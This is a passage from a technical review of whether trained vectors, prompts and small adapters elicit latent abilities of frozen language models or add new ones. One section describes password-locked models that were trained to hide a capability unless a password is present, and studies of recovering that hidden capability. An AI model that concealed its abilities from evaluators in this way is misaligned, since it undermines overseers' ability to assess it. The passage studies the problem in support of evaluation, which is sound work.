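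Genewein and colleagues also used transformers that they had first trained on the random coins. A soft prompt could adapt one of these perfectly to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The researchers also tried every possible prefix of six real coin flips, and none could do this. When the target was the pair of coins, LoRA and full fine-tuning both reached the best possible score, but no soft prompt did, even with 25 vectors.

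The arithmetic of the task explains why. Suppose ten flips have produced six heads. If the coin must be one of the two, the 80% coin is 16 times as likely as the other, and the best prediction for heads is 0.76. With four heads, it would be 0.24. A model trained on random coins predicts 7/12, or 0.58, after six heads and 5/12, or 0.42, after four, so its predictions change far too little. Putting extra flips in front makes the problem worse, because each new flip then counts for less. Soft prompts don't have to imitate real flips, so this argument doesn't strictly apply to them, but they didn't solve the problem in the experiments either.

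So a frozen model can acquire some behaviours it never learned, but not all of them. It depends on what its weights, trained or random, already compute.

### One vector and *Alice in Wonderland*

The biases and prompts worked on new images and new coin flips, so they supplied something like a skill. A trained edit can also supply content. In a memorization test in *ReFT*, the researchers trained a rank-1 edit at one layer, on the last token of a short, meaningless prompt. They used the version of LoReFT that sets the subspace to a constant:

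h + Rᵀ(b − Rh)

For LLaMA-7B, R is a single direction with 4,096 numbers and b is one number, so the edit has 4,097 trained numbers. Because the prompt never changes, h at this position is always the same, and the edit amounts to inserting one fixed vector. The researchers trained the edit for 1,000 passes to make the model continue with the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

With the edit at most of the layers, the model recited the first 2,048 tokens without a mistake. It failed badly on longer passages, possibly because LLaMA's original training used texts of no more than 2,048 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model did better on passages of up to 2,560 tokens.

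The researchers then repeated the test with text that the models couldn't have seen. The models recovered much less of the book when the researchers scrambled its word order. With random tokens, both models recovered only about 128 tokens.

LLaMA's original training data very likely included *Alice*, so the vector mainly had to select a text that the model had already learned, at least in part. The model had no earlier record of the random tokens' order, so all the information about which token comes next had to come from training the vector. If the researchers drew the tokens uniformly from LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000, each token contains about 15 bits of information, and a sequence of 128 contains about 1,900.

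The same kind of intervention therefore mostly elicited an existing ability with the book but taught a new one with the random tokens. In both cases the weights were frozen, the intervention edited one site, and training adjusted 4,097 numbers. An observer who knew only these three facts could not tell which had happened.

Another version of the test used up to 256 prompts, each containing a different identification number. The model had to answer each prompt with a single token randomly assigned to that number. With a single rank-1 edit at layer 20, the larger model learned the whole list almost perfectly. The edit sets the hidden representation to the same value along one direction for every prompt, so the frozen layers must have produced the different answers from the rest of each number's representation. This resembles the random image network, in which frozen weights compute many things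 and training selects a useful combination.

### Larger stores of text

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) took this kind of storage much further, training input vectors from which a language model could reconstruct a given text. One vector could hold 1,568 tokens, and capacity rose almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, the small model Llama-3.2-1B could recover 7,168 tokens. That is 448 tokens per vector, or between four and five trained numbers per token.

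Trained key-value caches can hold whole collections of documents. *Cartridges* (2025) describes using gradient descent to train a cache that replaces the larger one a model would compute from the documents. A model first generates practice conversations about the documents. Training on these conversations then adjusts the cache until a model with only the cache gives nearly the same next-token probabilities as one with the documents in its prompt. On difficult tests with long texts, models did as well with the trained cache as with the full documents, while using 38.6 times less memory.

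One of those tests was MTOB, in which a model translates Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, with the help of a grammar book. The trained cache let a model with a normal limit of 128,000 tokens work with 484,000 tokens of material. The model's frozen weights already gave it the ability to use a grammar book, but it presumably knew almost no Kalamang before the cache supplied that knowledge.

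*Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large document collections, again freezing all the model's own parameters and training only the cache's vectors. A cache with 32 layers, 1,000 positions, and keys and values of 1,024 numbers each would contain about 65.5 million trained numbers. If a model with such a cache answers questions about a company's private files, nobody would conclude that the answers were already in its weights.

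### Can a prefix teach a skill?

Storing a text is different from learning a skill, and some researchers argue that trained prefixes can do only the first. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, analysed prefix-tuning, which puts trained vectors in front of the input at each attention layer. Within one layer, the effect on attention's output is

new output = (1 − α) × old output + prefix's contribution

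where α is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. Suppose a token divides its attention among three words in shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a prefix takes 40% of the attention, the shares fall to 0.3, 0.18 and 0.12. They are still in the ratio 5:3:2. The prefix can add something to the output, but it can't make the third word matter more than the first.

Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefix-tuning is strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning. They argue that it can elicit skills the pretrained model already has but can't teach a task that requires new attention patterns. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related limit for a single-layer transformer with fixed weights. Under certain assumptions, no trained prompt can make the transformer memorize a particular two-example dataset, because the examples share a token and the prompt can't control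 that token's output separately in each one.

Success with a trained prefix would be good evidence of a latent skill if these limits applied to language models in general, but both arguments are clearest for a single layer. In a deep model, whatever the prefix adds at one layer changes the vectors the next layer uses to calculate its attention. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, found that prefixes considerably shift the attention patterns of large language models, and that longer prefixes shift them more. They still found prefix-tuning weaker than LoRA, which they attribute to the size of α. A long prefix takes attention away from the user's text, while a short one has little influence when the text is long. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) also reached a more permissive conclusion in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*.

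The single-layer limit applies even less to ReFT. A prefix adds positions without changing the words' own vectors, at least in the first layer, whereas a ReFT edit changes the hidden representations of the prompt's words, and so the keys that the next layer uses to divide its attention among them. Editing the last token also changes what that token attends to, as Wang, Engels and colleagues found with their risk-taking vector.

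Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, tried to teach skills to a frozen model. They first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting the digits, reversing them or adding 1 to each. They then froze the model and trained 20 input vectors on 100,000 examples to stand for a new operation. One new operation moves the last digit to the front, so 472 becomes 247. The other turns odd digits into 0 and even digits into 1, so 472 becomes 101.

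The model learned to combine both operations almost perfectly with others that appeared in the training examples. It could also combine them with an operation that the researchers had left out of those examples, with an average accuracy of 72% for the first and 85% for the second. LoRA did worse on these new pairs, so here the model with unchanged weights learned the more general version of the skill.

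The second operation wasn't entirely new, because the model could already do it by combining two of the original seven. Adding 1 to each digit turns 472 into 583, and changing odd digits to 1 and even digits to 0 then gives 101. This works for every digit if 9 becomes 0. The first operation can't be built from the original seven, but it may have appeared in Qwen's ordinary pretraining data, so even this experiment doesn't show that the vectors taught a skill from nothing.

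### Abilities hidden behind a password

To test the opposite case, researchers need a model that has an ability but doesn't normally show it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, created such models by fine-tuning them to give a strong answer when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model's answer otherwise. They could use the password to confirm that a model had the ability, and they then tried to recover the ability without it.

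This design follows from their definition of a capability. A model has one if it performs the task well for some reasonable prompt that doesn't itself provide the ability. Asking the model to act as a professional French translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. Trained vectors raise the same problem because they can also provide the ability, in a form that nobody can read.

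The researchers first tried ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, which they call demonstrations. The table shows how many demonstrations it took to recover most of the hidden performance on problems the model hadn't trained on.

| Task | Problems in the dataset | Locked model | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek 7B Coder | Often one |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek 7B Math | Often one |
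| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek 7B Coder | Often one, but a gap remained |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | A few hundred |

A model can't learn competition mathematics from one worked solution, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from abilities it already had. Multiple-choice questions probably needed more examples because each answer is a single letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorize.

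Other results suggest that the demonstrations acted more as a signal than as lessons. Training on one area of mathematics restored performance in the others. Training on code could restore performance in mathematics, and vice versa, even when the researchers had used different passwords for the two. As a check, they trained the locked models on the weak model's poor answers. To their surprise, this slightly raised the scores on two of the four tasks.

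Elicitation was less reliable without good demonstrations. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which recovered most of the ability on the two coding tasks. It worked less well on mathematics because the locked model, imitating one that was very bad at the subject, rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. When the researchers instead locked a model to output random tokens, reinforcement learning couldn't get started, although the hidden ability was intact in both cases.

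These models may be easier to unlock than a model with a naturally hidden ability, for two reasons. The researchers had just trained the strong answers into them, which may have made the ability unusually easy to bring out. Fine-tuning also often makes shallow changes that more fine-tuning can undo. To check the second problem, the researchers trained tiny transformers from scratch, with the password rule in place, to apply a chain of simple functions to four digits. These models could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many examples as models that had acquired the rule through later fine-tuning.

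### When steering misses a hidden ability

Hofstätter and colleagues made the locked abilities harder to recover and tried more ways of recovering them. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built some with a method based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts the hidden representations a model would use to produce a certain kind of answer. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction and on writing programs.

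On the multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques brought out the hidden knowledge in both kinds of model. These techniques included showing the model a few solved examples and writing the first words of its answer. Activation steering failed on both kinds. On the programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' ability. Combining techniques generally helped.

The steering result is clear evidence that a failed intervention doesn't show that an ability is missing, since prompting drew out the same knowledge from the same models. It is weaker evidence about representation fine-tuning. The paper's abstract groups steering with prompting and contrasts both with fine-tuning, which suggests that the researchers computed their steering vectors from activations, as Panickssery and colleagues did, but the abstract doesn't specify. If they did, the experiment doesn't show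 whether a trained edit such as LoReFT would have failed too.

One plausible reason a computed vector would work poorly here is that, without the password, researchers can't record the model's activations while it uses the hidden ability. They can compare its activations on correct and incorrect answers, but the difference may have little to do with the lock. Gradient descent doesn't require such a recording, because it can search for any edit that makes the right answers more probable, including one that the model would never produce itself.

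This freedom makes training better at finding hidden abilities, but it also lets training add new ones. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend that evaluators use fine-tuning whenever they can, because it was the most reliable method in their tests. Fine-tuning on one demonstration, as in the password experiments, seems unlikely to have taught the model much. But Greenblatt and colleagues warn that very large fine-tuning runs can teach a model new abilities, and the random tokens and coin flips show that training can do this without changing any weights.

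## If a trained vector restores reasoning, was the reasoning already there?

In the clearest experiment of this kind, the models probably had most of the ability before the vectors were trained. The evidence comes from the untrained models, which could solve many of the same problems when their prompts included a few worked examples, and not from the success of the trained vectors. The untrained models' near-zero starting scores mostly reflected something other than an inability to reason.

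### One trained vector per layer

Researchers disagree about whether the reinforcement learning used to train "reasoning models" creates the ability to reason step by step or strengthens an ability the model already had. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) tests the second view by freezing the weights of four models and training one vector s for each layer. At every token position, the layer's output h becomes h + s. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so the method trains 131,072 numbers, equal to 0.0016% of the model's parameter count.

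For each maths problem, the model writes N solutions, with N between 16 and 128 depending on the model. A solution earns a reward r of 1 if it gives the correct answer inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a box, and 0 otherwise. The training program then compares each reward with the group's average:

aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_N)/N

Training makes solutions with a positive *a* more probable and those with a negative *a* less probable. If 2 of 16 solutions are correct, the average is 0.125, so *a* is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 for each correct solution and 0 − 0.125 = −0.125 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, *a* is zero for every solution and the problem has no effect on the vectors.

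The researchers also trained all the weights of each model in the same way, and separately a rank-4 LoRA on one MLP matrix per layer. These are the GSM8K scores after training on GSM8K, averaged over eight attempts at each of 500 test problems:

| Model | Untrained | Trained vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 73.84 | 76.49 | 78.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.26 | 79.89 | 85.41 | 86.49 |
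| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.08 | 70.36 | 74.24 | 76.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.03 | 87.22 | 85.41 | 87.22 |

On Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors produced more than 90% of the improvement that full fine-tuning did, and on the instruction-tuned Llama they produced all of it. When the researchers trained and tested on MATH, a set of competition problems, the vectors trailed full fine-tuning by two to five points on three models and beat it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 51.4 to 44.5.

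That last result suggests that full fine-tuning could have done better. Full fine-tuning can in effect adjust everything the vectors adjust, so the seven-point loss must come from how the training went. The researchers suggest that training fewer parameters helped prevent overfitting, and acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings.

### An assumption that the scores don't test

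In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Sinii and colleagues conclude that their results support the view that the reasoning skills "pre-exist in the base model". This conclusion depends on their stated "working assumption" that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains, not create new ones.

If the assumption is true, any success with a steering vector shows that the necessary features were already in the model, and the comparison with full fine-tuning adds no further evidence of that. If it is false, training may have stored something new in the vectors, and the scores could still be exactly the same. The table would support the assumption only if we had reason to expect lower scores if the assumption were false.

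Constant vectors leave the calculations for each new problem to the frozen layers, which is some reason to think the reasoning was already there. But the biases that Williams and colleagues trained in random networks did the same, and those networks had no skill to amplify. A single trained vector also made LLaMA recite random tokens. Neither result shows that a few dozen vectors can teach a language model arithmetic, but they do show that trained vectors don't always work by amplifying a skill the model already has.

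In the abstract of the version published in November 2025, Sinii and colleagues make the narrower claim that the results tighten the upper bound on how many trained parameters high-level reasoning requires. The scores support this claim directly because it concerns the size of the change, not where the skill came from.

### What does a score of 0.63% measure?

The grader accepted about 25 of the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B's 4,000 attempts (eight at each of 500 problems). The grader gave credit only for correct answers inside \boxed{}. A base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, may solve a problem and state the answer in some other form, or carry on writing unrelated text.

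Published scores for the same models give a better idea of what they could do. In these tests, the prompt contains four to eight solved problems before the new one. The scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B come from Qwen, the team that develops the models, and the others come from the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024).

| Model and test | Untrained, in the vector experiment | Untrained, with solved examples | Trained vectors |
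|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3 | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 56.7 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 1.5 | 35.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 28.7 | 49.8 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.8 | 20.3 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the vectors raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 73 points, and solved examples alone would account for about 68 of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the examples would account for 56 of 69 points on GSM8K and about 19 of 21 on MATH. The tests used different samples of problems and probably different graders, so gaps of a few points mean little. But the gains from solved examples are large enough to show that most of the improvement came from an ability the models already had. Developers had published the scores with solved examples before anyone trained the vectors.

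*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports almost the same scores for the 8-billion-parameter base model, 57.2 on GSM8K and 20.3 on MATH, and also checks whether the models could have simply memorized the benchmark. Text similar to 41% of the GSM8K test problems appeared in the training data, but the researchers estimated that this hadn't raised the 8B model's score at all.

Solved examples also prompt a model to reason in steps, so they don't isolate the effect of the answer format. Regrading the untrained models' original answers with a program that accepts any clearly stated result would isolate it. The testing method matters a good deal even for the instruction-tuned Llama, which is already trained to answer questions. It scored 66.0 on GSM8K in the vector experiment, 76.6 in the Qwen2.5-Math report and 84.5 in Qwen's comparison. Its score with the vectors, 87.2, is less than three points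 above the highest of these.

Random sampling also lowers the starting scores. The researchers drew each token at random according to the model's probabilities (temperature 1), so one unlikely token could spoil an otherwise sound calculation. In a later study by the same group, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 11.7 on six maths benchmarks with random sampling and 21.5 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Trained vectors raised the sampled score to 25.8, but switching the untrained model to greedy decoding gave about 70% of that 14-point improvement.

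The remaining improvement is largest for the two Qwen models on MATH, at about 16 points each. It might be new skill, or latent ability that four examples in a prompt failed to bring out. Matching full fine-tuning can't settle the question, especially when full fine-tuning may not have taught the model much either. On MATH, the vectors came close to full fine-tuning for the base Llama-3.1-8B, but full fine-tuning brought that model only to 27.4, while Meta's own instruction-tuned version scores around 50.

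### What the vectors do inside the model

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained vectors one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out how they work. Most single vectors helped, but none did as well as vectors in every layer. In the Qwen model, the average score over the six benchmarks rose from 14.3 before training to about 40 with the best single vector, 42.9 with vectors in every layer and 43.8 with full fine-tuning.

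The vector in the last layer is the easiest to understand, because no later layer processes it. It changes the model's predictions by favouring some tokens over others, in much the same way at every position. In the Qwen model, it raised the average to 29.4, a gain about half as large as that from full fine-tuning. The token it favoured most was "To", and the effect was concentrated on the first token of the answer, where "To" might begin a sentence like "To find the total, we add the two amounts".

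The researchers then removed the vector and put the word "To" at the end of each prompt. The untrained model's score rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector and roughly a third of the gain from full fine-tuning.

This is much better evidence of a latent ability than the vectors' scores. A trained vector of 3,584 numbers might contain something learned from the maths problems, and nobody can read it to check, whereas the word "To" contains no mathematics. Replacing the vector with "To" keeps most of the benefit, so that part must come from what the frozen model does after such an opening. The experiment tests, in one case, the assumption about amplification that the earlier study had to take for granted.

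It covers only one vector, however, and the effect was weaker in Llama. The favoured opening there was "Step", and the last-layer vector produced only a modest part of the improvement from full fine-tuning. With greedy decoding, adding the word "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. The researchers suggest this is because the vector stays active after the first token, so it also disturbs the later steps.

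The next-to-last vector passes through one more layer. In the Qwen model, it works mainly through that layer's MLP and leaves the attention pattern almost unchanged. Attention at a position takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions, with weights that add up to 1. If the vector adds the same amount to every item in the average, the result changes by that amount, whatever the weights. The vector can therefore pass through attention as a constant shift, and a vector trained just after the attention step worked equally well.

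This vector also favoured "To" and words that continue a calculation, such as "calculations" rather than "solution". The researchers think this may stop the model from finishing too early. These preferences fit the idea that the vector encourages a habit the model already has. The vector's effect through the MLP is less informative, because trained biases also gave random networks new abilities by shifting the inputs to an MLP's hidden units.

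The first study's attempt to interpret the vectors is weaker evidence. Sinii and colleagues listed the 50 tokens closest in direction to each vector and asked a language model to group them by topic. In the instruction-tuned Llama, a vector near the end of the model matched words such as "because" and "therefore", and one in the middle matched words about correctness. But a vector in the third layer matched programming terms and people's names. Dozens of layers process that vector before it affects a prediction, so its resemblance to certain words may have little to do with its effect.

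The group also moved complete sets of vectors between related models, such as the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 0 is the receiving model's performance without vectors and 1 is its performance with its own, the base Llama's vectors scored 0.74 in the instruction-tuned version, while the instruction-tuned version's vectors scored 0.28 in the base model. The median score across all 14 pairings was about a third, and one set made the receiving model worse.

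Transfer suggests that the vectors rely on structure that the related models share and that existed before the reinforcement learning, which fits the view that the reasoning was already latent. It isn't decisive, because related models might also respond alike to new information in a vector, and a preference for a certain opening word or for boxed answers should transfer easily. As with the "To" experiment, though, the result could have been different. If the vectors had failed to transfer, that would have counted against a shared mechanism.

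### Training without the answers

Reinforcement learning normally depends on an answer key, which is one possible source of new information. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained vectors without one. For each problem, the model writes 32 to 64 solutions, and the most common answer serves as the key. Solutions that match it get a reward of +1 and the rest get −1, even if the majority is wrong. The researchers used two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and trained only a bias vector for each of the 28 MLPs, or 100,352 numbers per model.

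Both training and testing used MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The next table compares the results with simple voting, in which the untrained model answers each problem many times and the most common answer is taken as final.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 45.9 | 56.0 |
| Untrained, majority vote | 73.4 | 65.5 |
| Trained biases, no answer key | 76.7 | 79.5 |
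| Trained biases, correct answers | 75.5 | 77.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, no answer key | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, correct answers | 87.9 | 85.1 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, voting alone achieves about 90% of the improvement from the trained biases. Voting adds no mathematical ability, so most of this improvement was already latent in the model, and training mainly made the model give its most common answer on the first attempt. Some of the benefit of voting may again come from formatting, if answers that the grader can't read don't count as votes.

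Qwen reports that the same model scores only 49.8 on the full MATH test with four solved examples in the prompt. Prompting with examples can therefore miss much of a latent ability, so the 16 points left over in the earlier experiment are not good evidence that the vectors taught the smaller Qwen models anything. The case is less clear for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because voting accounts for only about 40% of its improvement. But the rest of the improvement can't have come from the correct answers, because the training didn't use them.

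Training the biases with the correct answers didn't improve scores, but full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B with those answers raised its score by 11 points. The fully fine-tuned model may have learned more mathematics, or it may have memorized answers to problems that were also in the test. Memorization alone can't explain the gains from the trained biases, because on 4,500 other MATH problems they raised the share solved from 46.3% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 52.5% to 75.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

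Vakada and colleagues also applied the method to questions about images and audio, and checked where the improvements came from. On AI2D, a test about diagrams, part of the improvement came from answers that the grading program could now read. On an audio test, questions that involved counting speech sounds made up 15% of the total but accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. On MathVista, which combines maths and images, the trained model answered 0 to all 49 questions about the age gap between people. Rewarding agreement with the majority can strengthen a bad habit as easily as a good one, and a higher overall score doesn't show which has happened.

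### Sampling the untrained model

Another way to look for a latent ability is to give the untrained model many attempts and count a problem as solved if any of them succeeds. Researchers call this pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 256 attempts with a probability of 92%.

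*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses this measure to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, across several model families and training methods. It concludes that the base models already had all the reasoning paths of the trained models. Training made correct paths more frequent on some problems, but on others the base model could find a correct path and the trained model could not.

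The training algorithm gives some reason to expect that the reasoning was already there. A problem has no effect on training if every attempt at it fails, so the first positive examples are all correct solutions that the base model produced itself. Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate of 0.63% was enough to begin training. If every problem had that success rate, about a third of the groups of 64 attempts would contain at least one success. This doesn't prove that the final ability was latent, since many small improvements could lead to solutions that the original model would almost never have written.

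There is also evidence that training can take models beyond their existing reasoning ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) samples a model repeatedly to find problems at or beyond its limits, gives it guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The two findings are compatible because the guidance brings in reasoning patterns from outside, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning works with what the model already writes. But the later result means that not every improvement in reasoning after reinforcement learning can be treated as elicitation.

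Repeated sampling has a weakness too, because it counts lucky guesses as successes. If a problem has 100 equally likely answers, a model that picks one at random has a 92% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Researchers therefore need to use problems whose answers are hard to guess, or check the reasoning as well as the answer.

### Transfer to problems outside the training set

If the vectors mainly bring out an existing ability, training them on one kind of problem should also help with others. Sinii and colleagues found this when they trained vectors on GSM8K and tested them on MATH. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 48.7, compared with 51.4 when trained on MATH, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.8, compared with 22.1 when trained on MATH. Grade-school word problems don't teach the number theory or algebra that competition problems require, so that knowledge must have already been in the frozen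 models.

This comparison also avoids a problem with training on MATH. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* notes that some of MATH's training problems are nearly identical to its test problems. For example, one training problem is to find the remainder when the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10 is divided by 8, and a test problem is the same except that the divisor is 9.

Transfer in the opposite direction was weaker. With vectors trained on MATH, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.2 on GSM8K, so the vectors brought out less of its ability than an ordinary prompt with solved examples, which gets 56.7 without training.

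Both datasets contain maths problems with boxed answers, so even the successful transfer could partly reflect the format. A stricter test would apply the vectors trained on maths to programming or logic puzzles, with a different form of answer and a grader whose format requirements the untrained model can already meet. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this kind of transfer between code and maths in their password-locked models. A similar result here would be hard to attribute to the answer format or the content of the training problems.

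## How much information does the trained change add?

A trained change can add far less information than its parameter count suggests, and even a very small change can raise a score a lot. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 parameters (26 bytes) and raised a model's score on grade-school maths problems from 76% to 91%. A course in arithmetic wouldn't fit in 26 bytes, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. But a few bytes can also supply something new, such as a password or a short rule, so a small change doesn't always show that the model already had the ability.

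### What goes into the budget

The optimization budget has five parts: trained parameters, numerical precision, examples, gradient steps and search.

The number of parameters and their precision determine the size of the file that stores the change. At 16 bits per number, the 2,097,408 parameters that LoReFT trained on the commonsense questions take up 4.2 megabytes, or about 34 million bits. File size limits how many different changes training can choose from, because at most 2ᵏ predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer (*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, 2026). The 13 numbers that TinyLoRA trains take up 13 × 16 = 208 bits, so training chooses among at most 2²⁰⁸ changes.

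The training examples also limit how much information the change can add. If we have the original model, the questions, and the training program with its random seed, we need only the correct answers to rerun the training and get the same parameters. The parameters therefore can't add more information than the answers do. The answer to a question with four options contains at most 2 bits, so the answers to 170,000 such questions contain at most 340,000 bits, about a hundredth of the size of LoReFT's file.

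The number of gradient steps affects how much a model stores from a fixed set of examples. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained LoRAs to memorize random tokens and found that the LoRAs stored 14% to 34% less after 16,000 steps than after 256,000. In reinforcement learning, extra steps also bring in new information, because the model makes new attempts and receives new rewards.

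Searching over settings adds very few bits. Choosing one of N settings adds at most log₂ N bits, which is about 19 for the 604,800 combinations in LoReFT's search. The choice of settings can still determine whether a method works, as it may have for the single trained vector on AxBench.

The next table compares four interventions from across the budget's range. The sizes assume 16 bits per number.

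| Intervention | Trained numbers | Size | Examples | Feedback | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed steering vector, width 4,096 | 0 | 8 KB | Two prompts or more | Contrast between prompts | Layer and strength |
| LoReFT, commonsense | 2,097,408 | 4.2 MB | About 170,000 questions | Correct answers | Rank, layers, positions, training settings |
| Reasoning vectors, Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 | 262 KB | GSM8K, about 7,500 problems | Right or wrong, many attempts per problem | A narrow range of training settings |
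| TinyLoRA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 26 bytes | GSM8K, about 7,500 problems | Right or wrong, four attempts per problem in each pass | Learning rate, rank, sharing between layers |

A computed vector also contains thousands of numbers, although gradient descent sets none of them. It can also be computed from a lot of data. *EasySteer* (2025) describes computing vectors for different kinds of reasoning step from 1,000 MATH training samples, the same number of examples as LoReFT used for instruction following.

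TinyLoRA is the only one of the four that changes the model's weights, and it is also by far the smallest.

### How few trained numbers are enough?

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of the improvement from full fine-tuning remains when training can adjust only a few parameters. If a model scores 20 before training and 80 after full fine-tuning, a score of 50 recovers half the gap. The researchers found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half the gap, while training thousands to tens of thousands could recover 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve described how the recovered share grew with the number of trained parameters across various tasks, model sizes and model families.

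This result is more informative because the researchers chose the 100 parameters at random. Searching for the best 100 among billions would have added information of its own. But the size of the gap depends on the starting score, so some of the recovery may come from learning an answer format.

TinyLoRA spreads its few numbers across the entire model. Ordinary LoRA can't shrink that far, because its thin matrices have to match the dimensions of the weight matrix they change. Even at rank 1, it trains about 3 million numbers in Llama 3 8B. TinyLoRA changes each weight matrix W as follows:

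W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard factorization of W. The columns of V are the input directions to which W responds most strongly, Σ gives the strengths of those responses, and the columns of U are the matching output directions. Morris and colleagues keep only the top two directions, so Vᵀ reduces the input to two numbers. The Ps are fixed random 2-by-2 matrices that mix those two numbers, and UΣ converts the result back to a full-sized vector. Training adjusts only the vs, which all the weight matrices can share. The 13 numbers can therefore alter billions of stored weights, but only in ways fixed in advance by the existing weights and the random matrices.

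Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91% when 13 numbers were trained, and to 95% when 120 were. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training, which would fit the idea that small changes work best when a model already has the relevant knowledge. Larger Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers than smaller ones to get within 5% of full fine-tuning.

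In another table in the same paper, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 numbers raises that only to 91.8%. Morris and colleagues took the 88.2% from an earlier study by Zeng and colleagues, and they don't explain why it is 12 points higher than their own starting score. The two studies probably used different prompts, sampling or grading. If so, most of the 15-point improvement may come from problems the model could already solve under the other test setup.

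In the same table, training 13 numbers on more difficult problems raised the average score on six harder benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2. The starting and full fine-tuning scores again come from Zeng and colleagues, so differences in testing may account for part of the 13-number improvement.

### What a 26-byte change cannot do

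The 13 trained numbers total 208 bits, too few to store many memorized answers. If every answer were a whole number from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, each would take about 10 bits, so 208 bits could hold about 20 answers.

We can use the same limit to bound how much of a score could be luck. Suppose training chooses among 2ᵏ possible changes and scores them on n randomly drawn problems. By a standard result in statistics, there is at least a 95% chance that the expected score on new problems is no further below the training score than

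√((k ln 2 + 3) / 2n)

With k = 208 and n = 7,500, this is about 0.10, or 10 percentage points. With LoReFT's 34 million bits and 170,000 questions, the formula gives more than 800 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA because such guarantees are only useful for extremely compact changes.

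The guarantee makes it unlikely that TinyLoRA's score on new problems depends on memorized answers. It doesn't show whether the model solves those problems with an ability it already had or with a compact new method.

### Why supervised training did worse

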